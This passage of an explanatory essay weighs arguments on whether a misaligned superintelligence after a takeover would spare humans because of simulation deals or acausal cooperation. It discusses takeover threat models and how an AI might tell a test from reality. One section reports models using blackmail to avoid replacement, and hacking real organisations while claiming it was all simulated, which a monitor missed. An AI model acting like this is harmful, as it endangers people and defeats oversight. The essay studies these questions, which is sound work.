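Matolcsi would give the AI a smaller reward if it treated humans worse. He would reduce the ten planets in proportion to the number of people it killed while taking over. He would give it only two if it permanently left just some people alive and free, or if it killed everyone but ran them as uploads. If the AI gets two planets for giving up one, s, its chance of being in a simulation, has to be above a third for the trade to be worthwhile.

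The figures of one planet and ten are only illustrations. Matolcsi accepts that the AI's main loss might be the delay to its expansion, which he puts at up to a hundred-millionth of everything it could reach for each year of delay. That is far more than ten planets, so the simulators would have to offer more. He thinks enough people would care about saving their families to provide the larger offer.

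These simulators would compensate the AI because they wanted AIs in other worlds to spare humans, so the deal is closer to a trade than to a reward for a good reputation. They would not be judging whether the AI was trustworthy, since they would hold all the power and it could never betray them.

### What the simulators would have to pay

Suppose there are 1,000 civilisations like ours. Ten succeed with AI, and the other 990 lose control of their planets to misaligned AIs. If each of the ten runs ten simulations, there are 100 simulated takeovers and 990 real ones. An AI that has just taken over has a 9.2% chance of being simulated, barely above the threshold. In total, the successful civilisations give away 1,000 planets, and the real AIs give up 990.

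These totals are almost equal because, at the threshold, the rewards only just make up for what the real AIs lose. Matolcsi admits that his title is misleading, since nobody is tricking the AI. Humans in luckier worlds are trading resources for the survival of humans in unlucky ones, and Soares doubts that there are enough lucky worlds for this to work. Anyone who values each extra planet as much as the last should consider it a bad trade.

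The number of simulations would not affect the decision of an AI that cared only about how many planets it got. If each of the ten civilisations ran one simulation and gave the AI 100 planets, the chance of being simulated would fall to 1%, but the total reward would be the same. Matolcsi still prefers many simulations, because an AI that reasons less neatly might be swayed mainly by believing it was probably in one.

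Once they were safe, successful humans might also decide not to give the AI its promised reward. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Wei Dai argued that people today cannot bind their future selves, just as an adult would ignore a childhood vow to spend a fortune on comic books. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of it. Turchin suggested that a young AI would not know whether humans would keep their promise and would give even odds. It should then expect half as many simulations, so the civilisations that did keep the promise would have to run twice as many or double the reward.

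Like other small incentives, the plan would do little to prevent killing during the takeover. Matolcsi says his argument is strong only against the view that a misaligned AI is more than 80% likely to kill literally everyone.

### An AI that only wants to survive

Some AIs might care only about their own survival, or about a task that gaining or losing one planet would hardly affect. Matolcsi thinks humans could ask much more of them. The simulators would guarantee such an AI's survival if it handed power to a new AI that was loyal to humans but also protected the old one. If it kept power and merely spared humans, they would give it a 50% chance of survival, and if it harmed people, at most 25%.

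The table uses those figures for the simulated case and invented figures for the real world. The AI thinks its world is equally likely to be real or simulated.

| What the AI does | Chance of surviving if simulated | Chance of surviving if real | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands power to an AI loyal to humans | 100% | 99% | 99.5% |
| Keeps power but spares humans | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Harms humans | 25% | 100% | 62.5% |

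On these numbers, the AI would give humans the universe as well as Earth. But Matolcsi sees a way for it to keep everything. It could conquer the universe, simulate its own early days many times, and let all the copies survive. If it expected to do this, it could assume that any simulation it was in was probably one of its own.

Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, made a similar objection about misaligned AIs in general. If humans win in only one world out of 100, the AIs that win in the other 99 can outnumber 1,000 simulations run by humans by running 11 each. In the AIs' simulations, a young AI could take over and do as it liked. Matolcsi answered that running simulations takes relatively few resources, and that the AIs would also have to outbid the humans. Some people would give several planets to save Earth, but an AI that valued all planets equally would never give several to gain one.

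### Could the AI tell, and would it see a threat?

Soares argues that an AI would know when it had reached the real world, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation people could build. A fake stock market might not react convincingly to a superintelligence's trades. Matolcsi agrees that people today couldn't fool a superintelligence, but the simulators he imagines would have the resources of many galaxies and would only have to fool a young AI. They could also tamper with its sensors and even its thoughts, though he has moral doubts about tampering with thoughts. The AI couldn't know what computers, or even what physics, existed outside the simulation.

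The AI could still investigate before committing itself, but the simulators would count that as breaking the rules. By investigating, it would lose ten planets if it was simulated and could save one planet if it wasn't, so the threshold of 1/11 applies here too.

However, an AI might infer that its world is real if it contains something that moral simulators would refuse to create. Matolcsi gives the example of a permanently miserable AI. Decent simulators would never create one, so such an AI could conclude that its world was real and that it was free to kill everyone. He accepts this risk because he thinks it is more important never to create beings who won't eventually be glad to exist. An AI might also take human suffering as evidence that its world is real. Matolcsi replies that simulated humans could be unconscious, be actors from outside the simulation, or be given a happy afterlife,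 and that the AI couldn't check.

Soares also argues that a sensible AI would ignore threats, because agents known to give in attract more threats. This is a serious problem for Nelson's promise to switch the AI off. Matolcsi tries to avoid it by giving even uncooperative simulated AIs a server, so that every simulated AI gains something from having existed. A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to resent his offer, since the simulations could only add to the number of paperclips.

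### Simulators who want something else

Matolcsi has most trouble with the objection that simulators might reward something other than kindness to humans. Soares sees no particular reason for them to care about it. They might instead reward the AI that was best at pursuing its own goals, or one that filled its universe with corkscrews.

The objection to Turchin's wager returns here in a stronger form, because some simulators might reward an AI for ruthlessness. Let k be the chance that the AI is in a simulation that rewards sparing humans, h the chance that it is in one that rewards killing them, and r the chance that its world is real. If both kinds of simulator offer ten planets, sparing humans is worthwhile when

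10(k − h) > r

Suppose, using invented numbers, that k is 15%, h is 3% and r is 70%, and that the simulators don't care in the remaining 12% of cases. The left side is 1.2 planets and the right side is 0.7, so the AI spares humans. If h rises to 9%, the left side falls to 0.6 and the AI doesn't spare them. If k and h are equal, the rewards cancel, however sure the AI is that it is being simulated. Turchin thinks an AI that accepted Bostrom's reasoning would put the chance of being in a simulation above 50%, and perhaps above 99%, but a high chance alone gives it no reason to be kind.

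The problem remains even if the AI gives up little by sparing humans, because a tiny difference between k and h would then determine whether it spares them, and that difference could favour killing.

So defenders need a reason to think k is larger. Matolcsi argues that an AI should ask who would want to simulate Earth on the brink of superintelligence. The obvious candidates are Earth's own descendants, human or AI, and he thinks the humans would have at least as good a reason as the AIs. He published his proposal mainly to give future AIs evidence that civilisations like ours think of such plans. He concedes that an AI might think of so many other reasons for simulating Earth that it would ignore simulators altogether.

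This is a good answer to the corkscrews, since simulators who wanted corkscrews would have no special interest in Earth. It is less convincing against simulators who study AI takeovers for their own purposes. An alien AI might simulate young AIs to find out what kind of neighbours to expect. It would want to see how they behaved without a bribe, so it might not reward any behaviour. A misaligned AI might also use simulations to test designs for its successor. Turchin expects it to test for benevolence, presumably because it would want its successor to spare it, but it might instead look for the design that took over fastest.

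### Present models that suspect a test

AI models already have to guess whether their surroundings are real, because developers often test them in invented scenarios. In one that Anthropic reported in 2025, Claude Opus 4 could use blackmail to avoid being replaced, and the researchers asked it to consider first whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested, which is roughly how a captured AI should behave.

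Events in 2026 suggested the opposite. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during hacking exercises. The instructions said that everything was simulated and that there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models online. Anthropic initially saw this as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had, arguably reasonably, taken what they found for part of the exercise.

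In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic published a fuller assessment and withdrew much of that excuse. It concluded that the models had been reckless and their reasoning biased towards whatever let them continue the task.

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model pieces of that evidence without the surrounding context, the copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. The researchers also reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the system was real. The model was then more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

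The other models responded differently. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and decided it was a full replica. The model later realized its mistake and stopped at once, but in most reruns it kept going. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. So a mistaken belief in a simulation can't explain everything that went wrong.

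Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do in the real world. An AI monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning from the original incident also accepted the claim that nothing real was at stake, and would have missed the incident.

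A model that suspects the blackmail test is a test of its ethics can expect its testers to approve of restraint, while a model told to break into a simulated network in the hacking exercises can expect them to approve of breaking in. In the terms used above, k is larger than h in the first case and smaller in the second. A superintelligence that had just taken over would have no instructions indicating which kind of test it might be in.

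Mythos 5's reasoning is also a reason to be cautious about the 1/11 threshold, which assumes that an AI estimates s impartially. An AI that wanted Earth's resources could find reasons to think that its world was real and nobody would reward it, or that its simulators admired ruthlessness. Matolcsi himself says an AI might refuse to take simulators seriously, however good the argument.

Believing that it may be in a simulation could make an AI that cares slightly about people treat them worse. Matolcsi would prefer simulated humans to be unconscious or played by actors, so an AI that took his proposal seriously would have reason to doubt that the people in its power could suffer. This doubt wouldn't change how a paperclip maximiser acts, but an AI that would have spared humans because it cared slightly about them might stop caring, and would then spare them only if it believed it would be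 rewarded.

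## Could sparing humans pay off through agents in other possible worlds?

Unlike simulators, some agents could neither see the AI nor reward it, because they live too far away for light from Earth ever to reach them, or in another branch of a quantum multiverse. A few writers think that even these agents could give a misaligned AI a reason to spare humans. The reason would come from acausal cooperation, in which agents who can't causally affect each other still act for each other's benefit because similar reasoning links their choices. Whether such cooperation makes sense depends on what a rational agent should count as a result of its choice.

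### Playing against a copy

Suppose an AI plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a near copy of itself in a sealed room. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it earns 4 and the other gets nothing.

An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its choice causes. It can't change what the copy does, and betraying earns it 1 more whether the copy cooperates or betrays, so it betrays. The copy does the same, and each earns 1.

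An agent that follows evidential decision theory asks what it should expect given each choice it might make. If near copies choose alike 95% of the time, it expects 2.85 from cooperating and 1.15 from betraying, so it cooperates.

An agent that follows functional decision theory also cooperates, but for a different reason. It treats its choice as the output of reasoning that the copy is also running, and picks the output with the best results. To see the difference, suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and a taste for smoking. A simple evidential agent might refuse a cigarette because accepting would be evidence that it has the gene, while a functional agent would accept because refusing can't change its genes.

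Updateless decision theory is a closely related idea, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned which situation it was in. Suppose an honest stranger who can predict your choices tosses a coin. On heads, the stranger gives you $10,000, but only if they predict that you would hand over $100 on tails. The coin lands tails. Most people would keep their $100, but an updateless agent would pay, because before the toss a plan to pay was worth $4,950 on average.

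So a causal agent has no reason to care how its choice relates to choices in other worlds, but other kinds of agent may. This doesn't make them friendly, and Soares stresses that a paperclip maximiser would cooperate with its copy only because it got more paperclips that way.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named this kind of cooperation "superrationality" in 1983. Oesterheld (2017) adapts his example in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. Twenty people who think alike each get a letter asking them to cooperate or defect, and they must answer without conferring. Anyone who cooperates gives each of the others $2, and anyone who defects gets $5. Each person ends up with $38 if everyone cooperates, compared with $5 if everyone defects.

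The players don't have to be exact copies. Suppose your decision to cooperate should make you think each of the other 19 is more likely to cooperate, by an amount r. You then give up $5 but expect $38r more from them, so cooperating is worthwhile when r is above about 13%. With a million players, r would only have to be above one in 400,000.

### Cooperation across a large universe

Oesterheld replaces the 20 players with agents spread across a universe so large that some of them surely think about such problems the way we do. He imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. That person could reduce it slightly more, for a gain of 1, or create a happy society full of art and science, which distant agents with other values would count as a gain of 100. Somewhere else, an art lover lives in a world that is already full of interesting things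 but has a lot of misery that would be easy to relieve. If the two reason alike, each gets more of what they value when both help the other's cause.

Oesterheld argues that a superrational agent should help even those who can't help it in return, because its choice may be linked to the choices of agents who can. For example, a paperclip maximiser might spare humans who can do nothing for it because, if it does, AIs elsewhere that reason the same way are probably helping agents that make paperclips.

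Let G be what the AI would gain if every agent that reasons like it did such favours, and r the amount by which its own kindness should raise its estimate of the share that do. Sparing humans is then worthwhile when

r × G > cost

If the AI again sacrifices a billionth of its resources for a reward worth 1% of them, r has to be above one in ten million.

Several things could reduce r or G to zero. The AI has to care about what happens in places it will never see, and an AI that cares only about its own survival gains nothing from paperclips made there. It also has to be unsure what the other agents will do. Oesterheld thinks superrationality matters little between people on Earth, because they usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. A superintelligence that could work out how distant minds behave would likewise learn little from its own behaviour. An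 evidential AI might even draw the opposite conclusion and treat killing humans as welcome evidence that it is the ruthless kind of agent that tends to win.

Humans may not qualify for help either. Oesterheld argues that only helping other superrational cooperators pays off in this way. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), which is about how agents should act when they are unsure which observer they are, similarly argues that cooperating with a causal decision theorist would be foolish, because they would not cooperate in return. An AI could conclude that it should preserve the few humans who would have done the same in its place but has no reason to preserve the rest.

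Researchers now call the idea "evidential cooperation in large worlds". The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work on it up to 2025, but says the topic is not currently one of the organisation's research priorities.

### The older brother

Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge’s Older Brother* (written around 2012, reposted in 2017) describes a pact of this kind between superintelligences. A new AI wakes up near the centre of its galaxy and realises within milliseconds that it is almost certainly not the first, and that it could not beat an older superintelligence. So it models the oldest and strongest rival it can imagine and tries to negotiate terms of surrender.

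The model replies that it is frightened too. Even the oldest superintelligence would not have known when it woke up that it was the oldest. If two star systems 1,000 light years apart may each have produced a superintelligence, neither superintelligence can tell whether it is ahead. Both do better under a rule that the stronger one will protect the weaker one's goals, or at least let it keep its own star system.

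The model then asks the new AI to also spare the living species that would one day have built the model. The new AI objects that "nonexistent beings hold no leverage". The model answers that if it does come to exist, it will destroy any superintelligence that would not have spared its makers. The new AI gives in and promises to leave inhabited systems untouched and to hide its own works. In the story, this is why humans see no aliens.

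This promise protects a species because it may still build a superintelligence, so it would protect humans mainly until they had built theirs. That AI could then kill them without breaking the promise, unless they might build a second AI, and Soares expects an AI to treat that possibility as a danger.

Readers of the story found other weaknesses. One pointed out that an AI considering the pact already exists, and nothing it does can undo that. If a species dies before building an AI, that AI will never exist to take revenge. A selfish AI would therefore make peace with every existing superintelligence and conquer any species that hasn't built one yet. The last part of the pact also relies on a threat, and Soares thinks sensible agents ignore threats.

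### Norms without negotiation

An AI could hardly model every possible partner and bargain with each. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, suggests in *Acausal normalcy* (2023) that an agent could more easily work out which norms most reflective agents would settle on, and follow those. He thinks respect for boundaries is a good candidate. Cell membranes, human skin and national borders are all boundaries, and agents of very different kinds could recognise that they shouldn't be broken through uninvited.

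A norm of respecting boundaries could protect humans even if they had nothing to offer, because weak agents have boundaries too. But the norm would have to cover the boundaries of the weak as well as those of equals. Most people who respect their neighbours' property still eat chicken, even though hens have bodily boundaries too. An AI trying to derive the norm by pure thought might likewise decide that it doesn't cover the weak.

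Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) is less comforting. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the powerful agents whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, which could include alien civilisations, simulators or agents in other parts of a multiverse. Bostrom argues that humans have moral and selfish reasons to build a superintelligence that would respect the host's norms and be a good member of its society. He warns that it could be unwise for humans to insist that their norms prevail whatever the consequences.

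Bostrom is advising people who are about to build an AI, and he leaves open what the host wants. If most of its members were misaligned AIs that had killed their makers, the host's norms would probably permit killing one's makers. The AI's guess about those norms would matter more than in the earlier cases, because no member of the host could ever correct a wrong guess.

### Is this still reputation?

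Reputation depends on what others know of an agent's past conduct, and agents in other possible worlds know nothing of the AI's. In an online request for comments on a draft of the 2017 paper, Oesterheld explained that the other civilisations don't need to be able to check whether anyone helped them. A player facing a copy of itself only needs to know, before choosing, that the copy reasons in a similar way.

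This is a different argument with a similar conclusion. Its large advantage is that the AI can't cheat. An AI that planned to kill humans and forge the evidence would have to expect similar AIs to do the same, and forging evidence would be pointless because no other agent is observing it. The drawback is that sparing humans also can't persuade anyone. If distant agents reason differently from the AI, their behavior won't change however long it spares humans.

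### An AI that knows it has won

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players face the same choice. Humans in a superintelligence's power would have no decision left that could match the AI's, so the cooperation would have to come from AIs that are strong in their own worlds. A paperclip maximiser would gain from those AIs' kindness only if it reached something that makes paperclips, such as a defeated paperclip maximiser. It would gain nothing when another AI spared its own makers, unless those makers would produce paperclips. The strong AIs would therefore do better with a rule that protected weaker AIs but not the species that built them.

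An AI that wants things only in its own world has even less reason to spare humans. Once it knows that it is strong, kindness from agents in other worlds can't help it. An updateless AI might be kind anyway, because it follows the plan it would have made when it could still have turned out weak. But if the plan is to leave each weaker agent one star, the AI loses a star when it is strong and keeps one when it is weak. If it values every star equally, the plan benefits it only if it expected to be weak more often than strong. A reader of Alexander's story pointed out that such an AI would prefer a 50.001% chance of the whole universe to a guarantee of half. The pact suits agents that strongly want a small amount of something, such as their own survival.

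It is also unclear whether a superintelligence would be updateless. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, wrote in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that he no longer fully endorses it, though he still prefers it to any other specific approach. He finds it puzzling that an agent should let its earlier, less informed self overrule it. Anthony DiGiovanni, another commenter, cares only about the real world and thinks it would be a mistake to act as if he cared about worlds that turned out not to exist. Matolcsi thinks the first AI to take over might well reason causally.

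Oesterheld notes that in some problems of this sort, a causal agent would have a reason to rewrite itself as a different kind of agent, to influence predictions that others had yet to make about it. That gives it no reason to cooperate with agents in worlds that its rewriting could not affect.

### What could the weak bargain for?

Even updateless agents might leave the weak very little. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) cites the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining, in which a fair deal depends on what each side would get without one. Without a deal, an AI that has already won gets everything and humans get nothing. If humans have nothing to offer, the AI can't gain from any deal with them.

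Humans do better if the parties bargain as they would have before the outcome was settled. Lucius Bushnaq compares this to Alice and Bob bargaining over a pie that Alice would win in a fight with probability 1 − p. They might agree that she takes nearly all of it and leaves Bob a share of roughly p. If humans had a very small chance of beating the AI, their share might keep them alive for a year instead of a billion years. Bushnaq sees no particular reason to expect either length of time.

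Greenblatt replies that p doesn't need to be large. He thinks a hundred-millionth of the AI's expected resources should be enough to stop it from killing people. He would naively guess that evolved species, or AIs loyal to them, control about half of all resources across the universe. Even if they control only a thousandth, he expects they would have enough to prevent the worst of the killing.

### Seventy-five coincidences

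The agents most likely to reward an AI for sparing humans are humans in worlds where they kept control of their AI, as in the trade behind Matolcsi's simulations. Soares doubts there are enough such worlds. On the many-worlds view of quantum physics, the universe keeps branching as chance events turn out in different ways. Soares starts with a branch where humans fail to keep control and considers how many events, each as likely as a coin toss, would have had to go differently for the same people to succeed. Each of these events halves the share of branches in which they succeed. With 75 of them, the share is one in 2⁷⁵, or about one in 4 × 10²².

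The survivors would have to compensate the AIs in all the other branches. Soares puts the limit at about 75 coincidences, beyond which the survivors' entire universe could not buy a single star for the humans who failed. At 65 coincidences it could buy about 1,000 stars, and at 85 about a thousandth of one.

The limit is stricter if the AI's main loss is delay. Greenblatt estimated that the AI would lose well under a billionth of its resources by sheltering living people, though that could still be many stars. If it lost a full billionth, the survivors would run out of resources at only 30 coincidences, since 2³⁰ is about a billion. If it kept people as uploads and lost only a trillionth, the survivors would run out at 40.

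Soares offers 75 as a threshold, not as an estimate of how doomed humanity is. The number of coincidences depends on how far back one looks. Someone watching an AI's factories close in has almost no surviving counterparts in other branches. Fifty years earlier, chance could have changed who was born, so many more branches might succeed. But people in those branches would feel less attached to us and have far more lost populations to rescue.

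He also distinguishes a person's uncertainty about whether humanity will succeed from the share of branches in which it does. Someone might give humanity even odds because nobody knows how hard it is to align an AI. If the problem is in fact far beyond us, humans fail in nearly every branch whatever odds that person gave, and there are almost no survivors who could reward an AI for sparing humans.

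Matolcsi finds such tiny shares hard to believe. A war over Taiwan, for example, could halt chip production and give people more time. He adds that Soares's own birth depended on quantum chance. If all the chance events of the past 50 years could change the odds of success by no more than one in 2⁷⁵, then Soares's life's work couldn't change them by more than that either, and he should be buying mosquito nets to prevent malaria instead. Greenblatt makes a similar calculation and gets a share of at least one in ten billion, which is far more than one in 2⁷⁵, but he admits that it would still make trade difficult.

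Soares answered that he works for the worlds in which his choices matter. His best guess was that it would now take more than 75 coincidences to save the worlds that really are doomed, though he hadn't thought about it in detail.

### Insurance before the diagnosis

Greenblatt's main reply is that the deal should depend on how likely success seemed before anyone knew the outcome. If many civilisations each gave themselves even odds of success, some would discover with more thought that they were almost certain to fail. All of them would still want to agree beforehand that those who succeed will use some of their resources to save those who fail.

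Soares objected that nobody shares a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a grapefruit-sized tumour. Greenblatt answered that the smoker could have joined at age ten.

The pool could include aliens as well as humans in other branches. Greenblatt thinks that even if aligning an AI is very hard, more than 0.1% of civilisations that look about as competent as ours would keep control. If 999 civilisations failed for each one that succeeded, and sparing each species took a billionth of an AI's resources, each successful civilisation would have to give up about a millionth of what it owned. Another commenter agreed that traders who ignored the outcome would discount humans by something like Soares's 85% chance of failure rather than by one in 2⁷⁵.

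Soares sees two problems with the pool. Civilisations as unprepared as ours may nearly all fail together, like houses insured against the same flood. Competent civilisations would notice that the deal is attractive only to those who don't examine their own prospects too closely, and they could find better partners, such as civilisations that can see them and respond to what they do.

If civilisations do tend to fail together, they might want to vary their approaches to AI safety. A LessWrong post from May 2025 is, going by its title, about whether civilisations should randomise if one survivor can rescue others. If each civilisation chose its approach at random, a mistake in one approach would be less likely to ruin them all. But a civilisation that believed it knew the best approach might have to risk its own survival on a worse one.

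Soares did give up one objection while he and Matolcsi were settling the terms of a bet Matolcsi had proposed. He had argued that survivors could never tell which civilisations had really died, so they would waste nearly all their payments on AIs that never existed. He accepted that survivors could avoid this problem by waiting until a real species nearby was about to launch a misaligned AI, then making their offer to that AI. He later added that this mostly comes down to the possibility of aliens buying us.

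### Where would generous agents spend their money?

Agents who would reward an AI for sparing humans would also need to prefer this to other uses of their resources. Soares argues that making paperclips takes the fewest resources in a paperclip maximiser's own universe, and creating flourishing civilisations takes the fewest in a universe with a friendly AI. Kind agents who want as much happiness as possible would therefore use their resources at home, because it would take more to create happy people in a universe whose owner wanted it for something else.

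Successful humans would also face rival bidders. Soares imagines an AI in another doomed branch that offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximiser turns its last planet into staples. If that AI's branch is common and successful humans are rare, the AI can outbid them.

Matolcsi answers that many people don't simply want as much happiness as possible. Someone who wants their own family to live in every branch where it exists can't get that by creating strangers somewhere else. Such people might offer more than an AI that values all planets equally, as Matolcsi argued about rival simulations. But here too, people who had long been safe might decide not to give anything in return.

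Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, adds that these trades can't increase the share of all worlds that humans control. They only let humans who succeeded give up some of what they have to help those who failed. If humans succeed nowhere, they have nothing to trade and would depend entirely on the generosity of aliens.
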